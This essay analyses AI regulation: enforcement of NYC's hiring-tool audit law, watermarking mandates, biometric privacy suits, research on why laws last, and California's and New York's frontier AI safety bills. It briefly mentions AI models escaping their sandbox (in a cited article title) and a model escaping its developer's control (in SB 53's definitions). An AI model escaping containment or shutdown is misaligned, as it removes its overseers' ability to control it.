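The statute applies only to tools used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's consumer and worker agency, DCWP, defined that phrase in its final rules in April 2023. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way.

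Suppose a manager gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight, an interview 40 percent and work experience 20 percent. The score does not outweigh the interview, so the employer needs no audit. If the manager moves five percentage points from the interview to the score, the employer needs one. The software is the same in both cases, and an applicant cannot see the weights.

*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) draws on the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules and on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Civil society groups had often asked the agency to drop the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Companies wanted to keep it, and it stayed. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. The researchers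 knew of no product that fully replaced human judgement in hiring, so the law's reach depended on the "substantially assist" test.

In Lauren Edelman's work, employers decided what the law required of them. Employers in New York can also decide whether the law there applies to them.

### What investigators found

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants. Most of the sample also came from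 a list of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are a poor guide to shops or warehouses.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer may have no audit because it uses no such software, because its software falls outside the law's definition, or because it is ignoring the law. The study's title is the researchers' term for this situation, where a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer broke the law. The researchers wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

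Employers without an audit could argue that they probably did not need one. The compliance rate depends on how many employers used covered tools, which nobody knows. If a tenth of the 267 employers did, about 27 needed an audit, and the 14 audits would mean that roughly half complied. If half did, only about one in ten complied.

Other evidence suggests that the innocent explanation is incomplete. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. In their experience, many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were that low. Before the study began, one employer had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

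Even if every silent employer is acting lawfully, the law has little effect, because a rule that exempts nearly everybody changes about as little conduct as a rule that nearly everybody breaks. To fix this, a city would have to change the definition if nearly all employers are exempt, but could enforce the existing rule if they are breaking it.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits by early November 2024. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue. Many audits also lacked demographic data for some applicants, which can change the result. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 50 applicants did not give their sex and 10 of them advanced. The women's ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67 if all 50 were women, and rise to 1 if all were men. The published figure would be 0.8 in either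 case.

Auditors had trouble getting data. The law binds employers, but software vendors often hold the records and do not want to share them. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a client with no data on applicants' gender had assumed an even split because about half the national population is female. Another said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could pick rows with excellent results.

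The law did change some behaviour. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, and some auditors said the work had pushed clients to document their AI systems for the first time.

### Enforcement by complaint

DCWP mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. Auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

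The agency had also checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. All 32 had published audits, so they were among the employers taking the law most seriously.

Officials replied that they saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The agency also licenses businesses and handles consumer fraud, whereas New York State has given its frontier safety law its own enforcement office. The city accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a way to find unreported violations. That refusal matters a lot because applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so they have no reason to complain.

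Other legislatures have borrowed from the law without copying its audits. Connecticut's SB 5 will require notices to applicants from October 2027 but no audit (Cunningham and Witt 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). It lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination suits, which could encourage companies to test properly. But judges could also give credit for a test without asking whether it was any good, as Lauren Edelman found they did with grievance procedures.

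### Duties that the technology cannot meet

Some duties go unmet because nobody knows how to meet them fully. Legislators worried about deepfakes have often proposed that AI companies "watermark" what their systems produce. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 such texts from 2022 to the start of 2025: 32 from US states, ten from Congress, and the EU's AI Act. Seven had been enacted. Two researchers coded each text for its scope, requirements and accepted methods, then compared the results with what the technology could do.

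The texts used "watermark" in different ways. Some used it for an invisible pattern inside an image, some included visible labels or information stored alongside the file, and others covered any method of tracing where content came from. Six bills did not define AI. A company subject to a vague text can choose the cheapest method that fits the wording.

The methods fail in different ways. Someone can crop out a visible label, and a screenshot doesn't keep a file's metadata. Invisible patterns survive more editing, but people need a detector to find them. In September 2025 the researchers knew of only three companies (Google, Meta and Amazon) that had deployed such patterns, and only Amazon offered the public a detector. Google has since added a check for its own images to its Gemini app. Text is harder to mark reliably because a user can ask a second model to rewrite it. Anyone who downloads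 an open model can also delete the code that adds the mark.

Programs that guess whether unmarked text is AI-generated can wrongly flag human writing. If one flags 1 percent of human-written text, a university that checks 50,000 student-written essays would make 500 false accusations. OpenAI withdrew its detector. It also developed a text watermark but decided not to use it, partly because of false alarms and because the watermark was easy to remove. In one survey, 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would stop using ChatGPT if OpenAI watermarked its output.

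California's 2024 law and the EU's AI Act require marks on AI-generated content to be robust only as far as is technically feasible. This avoids the problem Congress created in 1970, when it ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to provide a margin of safety that nobody could deliver. But the regulator has to know the state of the art, or companies will end up defining what is feasible. With a capable regulator, the duty would become stricter as the methods improve, without any amendment to the law.

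### When individuals can sue

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 had no agency to enforce it, but it became one of the most heavily litigated privacy laws in the country. The law requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting a fingerprint, face scan or voiceprint. People can sue a company that violates their rights for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless, plus lawyers' fees.

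Few people used the act until 2015. Then workers began to sue employers over time clocks that read fingerprints, and in 2019 the state's supreme court held that plaintiffs did not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. People have since filed well over a thousand suits. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about face recognition in photographs, Google paid $100 million, and TikTok paid $92 million.

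Companies also changed their practices. Clearview AI, which had built a face database from photographs on the internet, agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to most private companies across the United States. Facebook shut down its face-tagging system months after its settlement, though it gave broader reasons. Sony did not sell its robot dog in Illinois because the dog recognises faces, much as the employer in New York stopped using its hiring tools there.

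The backlash came from the way damages added up. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a company breaks the law every time it scans a finger without consent. A worker who scans a finger four times a day, 250 days a year, for five years could claim for 5,000 violations, or $5 million at the lower rate of $1,000 each. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it might owe 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. It settled for about $9.4 million. The court suggested that legislators reconsider the question, and in August 2024 they limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company. Judges then disagreed over whether the limit applied to older cases.

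The amendment left the consent rule and the right to sue in place, so the act is durable by the definition used here. Opponents had tried for years to weaken it, but succeeded only after a ruling had made the possible damages extremely large.

Texas has a similar law, from 2009, that only the state attorney general can enforce.

| Law | Who can enforce it | What enforcement produced | What happened to the law |
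| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City, hiring tools (2021) | City agency | Few complaints, rare action | Unchanged; state auditors criticised the agency |
| Illinois, biometric data (2008) | Anyone affected | Well over a thousand suits | Legislature limited damages in 2024 |
| Texas, biometric data (2009) | Attorney general | No suit until 2022, then $1.4 billion from Meta | Legislature exempted some AI training in 2025 |

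Private lawsuits keep a law enforced even when no official is interested in it, but they also give companies a stronger reason to attack it. Colorado's legislators met this resistance in 2025, when their first rewrite of the state's AI Act failed over a proposal for wider liability. Private suits also vary in value. Many in Illinois were about time clocks at ordinary employers that had never leaked a fingerprint, whereas a state official can pick the most serious offenders.

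### Reviving a dormant law

The Texas case is the best argument against dismissing an unenforced law. For thirteen years nobody sued under the biometric statute, and an observer in 2021 could reasonably have called it symbolic. Then the attorney general sued Meta, which agreed two years later to pay $1.4 billion. He could sue without a new vote in the legislature, where Meta could have lobbied against him.

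New York City may be about to test this with Local Law 144. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, took over DCWP at the start of 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given the agency more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's plan for AI relies heavily on enforcing existing city laws.

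In *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the New York City Council ordered a report on how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. The report could supply the missing figure for how many employers use these tools.

Levine also has more discretion than the law's record suggests. The three-part test that exempts most employers is in the agency's own rules, so the agency could change it to cover more employers without asking the Council, as long as it stays within the statute's words "substantially assist or replace". It could also require a particular employer to show how it weighs its software's scores. Either step would give employers a new reason to sue or lobby, and a later commissioner could reverse both. A larger budget is weak evidence that the law has been revived. A fine for an employer that wrongly decided it was exempt would be much better evidence, because so many others have made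 the same decision.

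## What makes a regulatory regime last

Political scientists used to assume that a law was fairly safe once it passed. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that when Congress closed an agency, it usually moved the agency's work elsewhere. Later researchers counted more carefully and found that legislators cut, rewrite or end programmes quite often, so they began to ask what the lasting ones had in common. Most of their evidence comes from American laws on pensions, health insurance, taxes and banking. Safety rules are a harder case because they usually cost a few companies a lot and help everybody else a little.

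### Removing the old arrangements

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows American reforms after enactment. Airline deregulation was one that lasted. Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress ended those controls and set a date for the board to close. Airlines then reorganised for competition, and several that could not adapt merged or went bankrupt. Restoring the old system would have meant rebuilding the agency, and few airlines would still have been organised to suit the old rules.

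The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which cut tax rates and removed many special exemptions, did not last as well. Congress did not change its procedures for passing tax bills, so companies could ask for new exemptions. George H. W. Bush, who was vice president when the act passed, pushed for some of these exemptions as president.

In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Patashnik argued that reforms tend to last when they build a coalition with a stake in them, weaken or divide their opponents, and lead people or companies to make investments that would be expensive to undo. He gives little weight to opinion polls taken when a law passes, because most people only form a settled view after the law has affected them. He gives more weight to organised groups because they know from the start what they stand to lose.

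### How a law creates its own supporters

Policy feedback is the way a law changes the politics around it. In an influential 1993 article, the political scientist Paul Pierson distinguished between resource effects and interpretive effects. A resource effect gives people the means or the motive to defend a law. For example, EconoFact's *Enacting Lasting Policies in an Era of Gridlock* (2021) describes how AARP, the American lobby for older people, gained millions of members by selling cheap insurance that topped up Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65. An interpretive effect changes how people see themselves or the government. Veterans who went to college under the G.I. Bill of 1944 became more active citizens, partly because they felt they owed something in return.

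Neither effect happens if people don't notice the law. President Obama's 2009 stimulus act cut payroll taxes for the middle class, but the cut was nearly invisible on a pay slip. Polls before the 2010 elections showed that few Americans knew about it.

*The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer 2013) gives other reasons why feedback often fails. Sometimes legislators never wanted it. They only needed the vote, so they passed a symbolic law that gives nobody enough to be worth defending. Even sincere sponsors can spread the benefits too thinly. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to test whether intensive help could revive about a dozen poor cities. To win votes, Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without adding money. No city received enough to make the programme worth fighting for, and Congress folded it into another programme within a few years.

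Timing can also weaken a law. The Social Security Act of 1935 began taxing wages in 1937 but promised no pensions until 1942. In 1939, Congress moved the first pensions forward to 1940 and added benefits for widows and other survivors. Social Security later became perhaps the best-protected programme in American politics, but it might not have if Congress had kept the original design.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened bank regulation after the financial crisis, is closer to safety law. Its main benefit is preventing another crisis, which voters can't see. It also left most of the details to regulators. In the first three months of 2011, 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on the act, and by September 2013 the agencies had missed 61 percent of the 280 rulemaking deadlines that had passed. Patashnik and Zelizer thought the banks would prefer a diluted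 law to a repealed one, since a weak law would still let them say they were supervised. That is roughly what happened in 2018, when Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Congress also loosened some other rules, mainly for smaller banks, but kept most of the act.

### Durability by design

Andrew Jordan and Brendan Moore study European climate policy, where, as with AI safety, a few companies bear the costs and the benefits are spread across everyone. They argue in *The Quest for Durability* that researchers have relied too heavily on pensions and similar programs as examples. Pensions create grateful recipients, but regulation mostly annoys companies, so its political feedback is more likely to be negative and to weaken the rule over time.

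Lawmakers may be able to plan for durability. Some provisions make a policy harder to abandon, such as long-term targets, regular public reports that keep the benefits visible, an independent agency, and standards that force companies to invest early. Others make the policy easier to adjust, such as monitoring and scheduled reviews. A good design needs both, applied to different parts of the policy. The goal should rarely change, the method can change with experience, and the exact settings (a limit, a date, a threshold) can change often.

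Pierson doubted that anyone can reliably design a policy to become entrenched, and thought that entrenchment usually happens by accident. Politicians also have little reason to plan a decade ahead when they face an election in two years. Jordan and Moore examine this question using four EU climate measures. One was a voluntary agreement with carmakers on carbon dioxide emissions, which ran from 1999 until the EU replaced it with a binding regulation in 2008.

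### What the counts show

The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell examined all 2,059 federal programmes set up between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. They found that a spending programme has about a 1 percent chance of ending in each of its first ten years. Patashnik adds that the chance of ending or changing substantially is 4 to 5 percent a year, and that about 15 percent of programmes are gone within 20 years. Since a 1 percent annual risk would end a little under 10 percent of programmes in the first decade, the rate in the second must be nearer 0.6 percent. A programme is more likely to end when the party that created it loses control of Congress.

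These were programmes that spend money, and someone usually misses the money. A rule that only costs companies money would probably do worse.

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) measured how long major laws went before Congress amended them. Laws passed under divided government were amended sooner, as were laws passed in years when the House and Senate disagreed more. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, laws also lasted longer when they were less complex and when fewer members of Congress had opposed them.

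Repeal is rarer than amendment. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* reports that Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead searched newspapers and reference books for every major repeal between 1877 and 2012 and found 89, or about two every three years. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, taxes and wartime measures were the most likely to be repealed. Repeals were also much more common when a united party returned to power after a long time in the minority. For example, the model implies that when Republicans took both chambers in 1995, a moderate increase in their unity (one standard deviation) would have roughly tripled the chance of a repeal. For a party that had already controlled both chambers for a decade, greater unity made no difference.

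Maltzman and Shipan found that laws last longer when one party controls the government, which seems to conflict with Ragusa and Birkhead's finding that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that only one party supported. One reason for the difference is that Maltzman and Shipan measured amendments, which can strengthen a law, rather than repeals. A party in full control can also write a coherent law, whereas a bargain between rivals may contain parts that each side wants to change later. But if the other party had no part in the law, it has a reason to campaign against it. Together, the findings suggest that the law most likely to last is one that a united government writes and many of its opponents vote for.

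These counts cover only Congress. State legislatures may change their minds faster, because one party often holds both chambers and the governorship. Colorado replaced its AI Act thirteen days after a new bill appeared.

### A survival formula

Suppose that in every legislative session a law has the same chance *h* of repeal. It survives one session with probability 1 − *h*, two sessions with probability (1 − *h*)², and *n* sessions with probability

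(1 − *h*)ⁿ.

If a law has a 10 percent chance of being removed in each session, it has a 35 percent chance of lasting ten sessions. Most laws will therefore be removed eventually, even if the risk in each session is small.

The research suggests that the risk falls once a law is established, so it makes more sense to give each session its own risk and multiply the probabilities of surviving each one. If the risk starts at 30 percent and halves every session, the law survives the first session with probability 0.7, the first two with 0.7 × 0.85, and the first three with 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.925.

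| Sessions since enactment | Still in force if the risk stays at 10% | Still in force if the risk starts at 30% and halves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 81% | 60% |
| 5 | 59% | 52% |
| 10 | 35% | 51% |
| 20 | 12% | 51% |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates. The law with falling risk does worse at first and much better later. About four-fifths of its lifetime chance of repeal falls in the first two sessions, and after five sessions it is almost safe. Early effort by its supporters therefore has a large effect. Cutting the starting risk from 30 percent to 15 percent would raise the law's long-run chance of survival from 51 percent to 73 percent, a larger gain than any they could achieve in the tenth session.

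Real risks are lower than these, at least for federal programmes. LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010) shows that the risk of repeal for landmark federal laws rises for about five Congresses, or ten years, and only then declines. This makes sense because a law's opponents usually have to win an election or two before they can undo it. A law is therefore in most danger before its duties begin, when only its opponents are well organised, and again when those opponents next take power, by which time it needs defenders of its own.

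### Steamboats and health insurance

The first American safety regulation of private industry shows how feedback can help a rule that companies resist. Boilers on river steamboats often exploded. In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati and killed more than a hundred people, and Congress passed a steamboat act that July. The act required yearly hull inspections and boiler inspections every six months. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, who received no salary, only a five-dollar fee from the shipowner for each inspection. The act set no standard for a safe boiler, and it told owners to hire "skilful" engineers without defining the term.

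The act stayed in force for fourteen years, but boilers kept exploding. It nearly fits the definition of a symbolic law, although one provision had some effect. In a lawsuit, an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise.

In 1852, after another run of disasters, Congress replaced this system with an effective one. Nine supervising inspectors, appointed by the president and paid by the government, oversaw local inspectors in the main ports. The inspectors tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed pilots and engineers and could revoke those licences. The supervisors met once a year to agree on common rules, so they could change some details without a new act of Congress.

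Deaths from explosions on passenger steamers fell in the years that followed, though a few years of data on rare and very deadly accidents are weak evidence. The act did not cover freight boats, and in April 1865 the passenger steamer *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi soon after an inspection, killing more than a thousand people. But Congress responded by extending the system in 1871. The inspection service later merged into other agencies, and the Coast Guard does the same work today.

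The licences also let pilots limit entry to their trade, which Congress probably did not intend. Mark Twain, a river pilot in the late 1850s, describes this in *Life on the Mississippi* (1883). A new pilot needed the signatures of two licensed pilots, so the pilots formed an association, refused to sign for outsiders and pushed up their wages. Within a few years of its passage, the act had given a skilled and well-paid group a strong reason to want federal licensing to continue.

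The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act did not last. President Reagan signed it in July 1988, after the House had passed it by 328 votes to 72. It was the largest expansion of Medicare since the programme began, limiting what older patients had to pay for long illnesses and promising to cover prescription drugs. By the theory's usual tests it should have survived, since it offered concrete benefits to a well-organised group that votes.

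Reagan had insisted that older people pay for the new benefits. About a third of the money came from a higher monthly premium, and the rest from an extra charge that rose with income, up to $800 a year for the richest. The charge began in 1989, but the drug benefit was not due until 1991. Many better-off retirees already had similar insurance from their former employers, so they would pay more for coverage they already had. Opponents also claimed, falsely, that every pensioner would owe the full $800, and even poorer pensioners who stood to gain turned against the act. In October 1989 the House voted 360 to 66 to repeal it, and the repeal became law by the end of the year. Only some smaller provisions survived, such as rules that stop a husband or wife from becoming destitute when the other enters a nursing home.

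The entitlement repealed in 1989 had wide support in both parties and a powerful group of beneficiaries, but those beneficiaries got it repealed because they were charged for it before they received the benefits. Econlib's *the 1989 repeal of an entitlement* points out that this repeal does not meet all the conditions for a successful repeal that Ragusa sets out in *Undoing Past Policies*. The case is a reason not to rely on any single feature to predict whether a law will last.

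### Six features that help a law last

The cases and counts suggest six features that make a regulatory law more likely to last, though each has at least one clear exception.

The most familiar reason a regulatory regime lasts is that it has beneficiaries who would notice if it disappeared. They complain, vote and join organisations, which makes repeal risky for politicians. Safety laws rarely have such beneficiaries, because nobody knows which passengers an inspection saved. People who work under the law, such as licensed pilots, can take their place. The Medicare act of 1988 is an exception, since its beneficiaries noticed it and wanted it repealed. The Clean Air Act is another, having lasted for decades even though the people who breathe cleaner air have never organised as a group.

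Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule can also come to defend it. Suppose a power company spends $10 million on equipment that costs little to run. Repeal would not return the money, but it would save a slower competitor from spending the same amount, so the company would rather keep the rule. American utilities spent about $18 billion on controls to meet a 2012 limit on mercury emissions, and in 2018 their trade associations asked the Environmental Protection Agency to leave the limit in place. In 2020 the agency withdrew its legal justification for the rule but kept the limit.

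The argument is weaker for a duty that costs a company $10 million every year, because the company would save money if the law were repealed and so has a reason to lobby for repeal. Yearly audits and reports are recurring costs of this kind, which is a problem for AI laws that rely on paperwork. Spain's support for solar power shows another limit. Investors built plants because the law promised them a high price for their electricity, but the government cut the payments after the financial crisis. Their investment did not protect the rule because someone had to keep paying them.

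Maltzman and Shipan note that companies spend less on compliance if they expect legislators to change the law soon, so a law that looks temporary gains fewer defenders.

An agency with staff and money keeps a law in use after the public has lost interest. Its officials write rules, find violations and argue for their own budget. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, courts and advocacy groups supported the federal housing department's efforts against residential segregation, but the department lacked the independence to act and achieved little. Section 230 has lasted without an agency, but that is possible only because it protects companies from lawsuits instead of imposing a duty on them.

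Independent funding does not fully protect an agency. Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and funded it through the Federal Reserve so that a hostile Congress could not defund it through the annual budget. In 2025 the bureau's acting director told staff to stop most of their work, and Congress cut the limit on its funding nearly in half.

A law also needs a legal form that courts accept. COPPA, which regulates data rather than speech, has outlived the indecency laws of its time. Drafters sometimes add a severability clause so that the rest of a law can survive if judges strike down one part. Such clauses made no difference to how soon a law reached court, according to the Grantome summary. Laws that were both complex and divisive, and laws passed under divided government, reached court sooner.

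Courts can strike down a legal arrangement they once accepted. Under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, states and counties with a record of discrimination needed federal approval to change their election rules. The Supreme Court upheld this requirement in 1966 and several times afterwards. In 2006 Congress renewed it for 25 years, and the Senate voted 98 to 0 in favor. But the formula that determined which places were covered still used data from the 1960s and 1970s, and in 2013 the Court struck it down as out of date. The approval requirement is still in the statute, but it now applies to almost no states or counties.

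Support from more than one party lowers the risk that a change of government will end a law. A party finds it awkward to campaign against a law it voted for, and may have promised its supporters that it would repeal one it opposed. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which extended health insurance to millions of Americans, survived even though no Republican in either chamber voted for it. In 2017 Republicans held both chambers and the presidency, but their repeal bill failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51. By then people were using the insurance, and hospitals and many governors wanted to keep it. Congress did remove several unpopular parts, including the penalty for going uninsured and a board meant to control costs. Patashnik notes that economists had considered some of these parts the most important for keeping spending down.

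Finally, someone must be able to update a law's technical details. The steamboat supervisors could do this at their yearly meetings, and the Federal Trade Commission has done it for COPPA. Without this power, a law falls behind the technology, or legislators have to reopen it and expose all of it to its opponents. But the power helps little if it is too hard to use. In 1971 the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted several hundred limits on workers' exposure to chemicals, many taken from a 1968 list by a professional association of workplace health specialists. In 1989 it tried to tighten or add 376 limits in a single rule. An appeals court threw the rule out in 1992 because the agency had not justified each limit separately. Most of the 1971 limits still apply.

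### When a lasting rule is wrong

All six features can protect a bad rule as well as a good one. Twain's pilots defended their licences because the licences kept wages high, and safety was at best a secondary reason. An AI law that requires outside audits will create an industry of auditors, who will defend the requirement whether or not the audits find anything.

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 shows that a mistaken rule can last for decades. It required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any steam vehicle on a road, and it limited the vehicle to two miles an hour in towns. The rule made some sense for the heavy traction engines of the time, which frightened horses. Parliament relaxed the flag requirement in 1878, but somebody still had to walk in front until 1896, ten years after Karl Benz patented a motor car in Germany.

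The best argument against designing AI laws to last is that legislators are writing rules about systems that change every few months, and some of what they now believe about the risks will turn out to be wrong. There is also a democratic objection, which Patashnik and Zelizer accept. If today's majority makes its choices very hard to undo, voters in ten years will have less say over policy.

A sunset clause, which sets an expiry date, is the most direct way to keep a law from lasting by default. It requires people who want to keep the law to win votes in both chambers and the signature of the president or governor, a burden that normally falls on those who want to change it.

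Expiry dates can help correct mistakes. Congress put them on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using one of these powers to collect records of nearly all American phone calls. The power was due to expire in June 2015, and supporters could not get a plain renewal through the Senate. Congress instead passed a law that ended the bulk collection. Without the deadline, critics would have needed to force a vote on a subject that congressional leaders preferred to avoid.

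For a safety law, however, a sunset clause adds risk at regular intervals. Suppose a law expires every five years and has an 80 percent chance of renewal each time. To be in force after 20 years it needs four renewals, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. An ordinary law with a 2 percent risk of repeal each year would have a 67 percent chance of lasting that long. These figures are invented, but sunset clauses do seem to make a law less likely to last when its beneficiaries are hard to organise. The federal ban on assault weapons expired under its sunset clause without being renewed.

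Patashnik advises legislators who must make some programmes temporary to choose those that will quickly gain strong supporters, such as dental care for pensioners, because the supporters will demand renewal. He says programmes with scattered beneficiaries should run for at least a decade. AI safety rules belong in the second group. A sunset clause would also discourage companies from investing in compliance, because they could hope the duty would end before the investment paid off.

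The other common answer is delegated updating, in which the legislature sets the duty and lets an agency change the details. This works for mistakes about numbers and methods, which are probably the most common kind in a new technical field. It cannot correct a mistake about the goal, and should not, because elected members ought to decide the goal. If British ministers had been able to exempt light vehicles by order, the requirement for a walking attendant might have ended years earlier.

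Delegation can weaken a law because an agency can loosen a rule as easily as tighten it, and lobbying an agency attracts less attention than lobbying a legislature. A new president or governor can also appoint people who dislike the law. Courts limit delegation too. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress has to state plainly what the agency may change. State courts follow their own rules on deference.

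Legislators can combine the two methods by making the duty to test permanent in the statute and putting an expiry date on the technical details. The agency would then have to reconsider a threshold or a list of required tests every two or three years. The Voting Rights Act might have fared better if Congress had treated its formula this way.

The drafters would still have to decide what happens if the agency misses the deadline for setting a new threshold. If the old threshold lapses, the law covers nobody until a new one appears, and companies gain from every delay, as the banks did under Dodd-Frank. If the old threshold stays in force, the law may cover the wrong companies for a while. That is easier to repair, because the agency can correct a bad threshold later without needing a new vote to bring the law back.

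## Frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law to prevent disasters caused by the most capable AI models. These laws start with few of the advantages that helped older laws last. Legislators in the three states agreed on nearly the same text after a stricter bill failed.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps) at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing critical harm, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

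Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely, a requirement that became known as the kill switch. They would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU never seriously considered a kill switch or duties on computing providers.

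The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Anthropic, which had won amendments, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, along with venture capital firms and many start-up founders, who feared liability for what other people did with freely available models. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed the bill, calling its concerns "hypothetical" in a letter to Newsom, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

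Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in late September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security" and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Murray Edelman similarly argued that strongly worded laws reassure people, who then stop watching. But the law Newsom signed a year later uses the same computing threshold and requires less of developers, so his objection applies even more strongly to that law. The cost to companies probably explains his choice better. CSIS found that the most burdensome state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

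### What SB 53 dropped and kept

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a policy report, which appeared in June 2025 and recommended transparency. Wiener rebuilt a smaller bill, SB 53, around the report. In July the bill still required outside audits, and a committee had just added a duty to disclose whether a developer could shut its models down. The final text includes neither requirement. Over the summer the revenue threshold for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by technology companies. An analysis by California Assembly staff called the result "very light-touch".

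The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025. The text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), contains four main duties and protections:

- **Safety frameworks.** A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and it must follow the plan.
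- **Incident reports.** Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury.
- **Whistleblower protection.** A developer may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the authorities or to their managers.
- **Civil penalties.** The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own framework.

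Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks they find from using their models internally, normally every three months. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments.

The definitions are narrow. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys property worth more than $1 billion. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control.

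The whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who found a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments.

The maximum fine for one violation, about $1 million, is small for the companies that the heavier duties cover. The smallest of them earns about $9.6 million a week. If a new model brought in just over a tenth of that, delaying its release by a week to finish a safety test would cost the company as much as the fine.

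### The RAISE Act before and after its amendment

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing, and some cheaper distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's output. Its sponsors had dropped audits and whistleblower protection before it passed.

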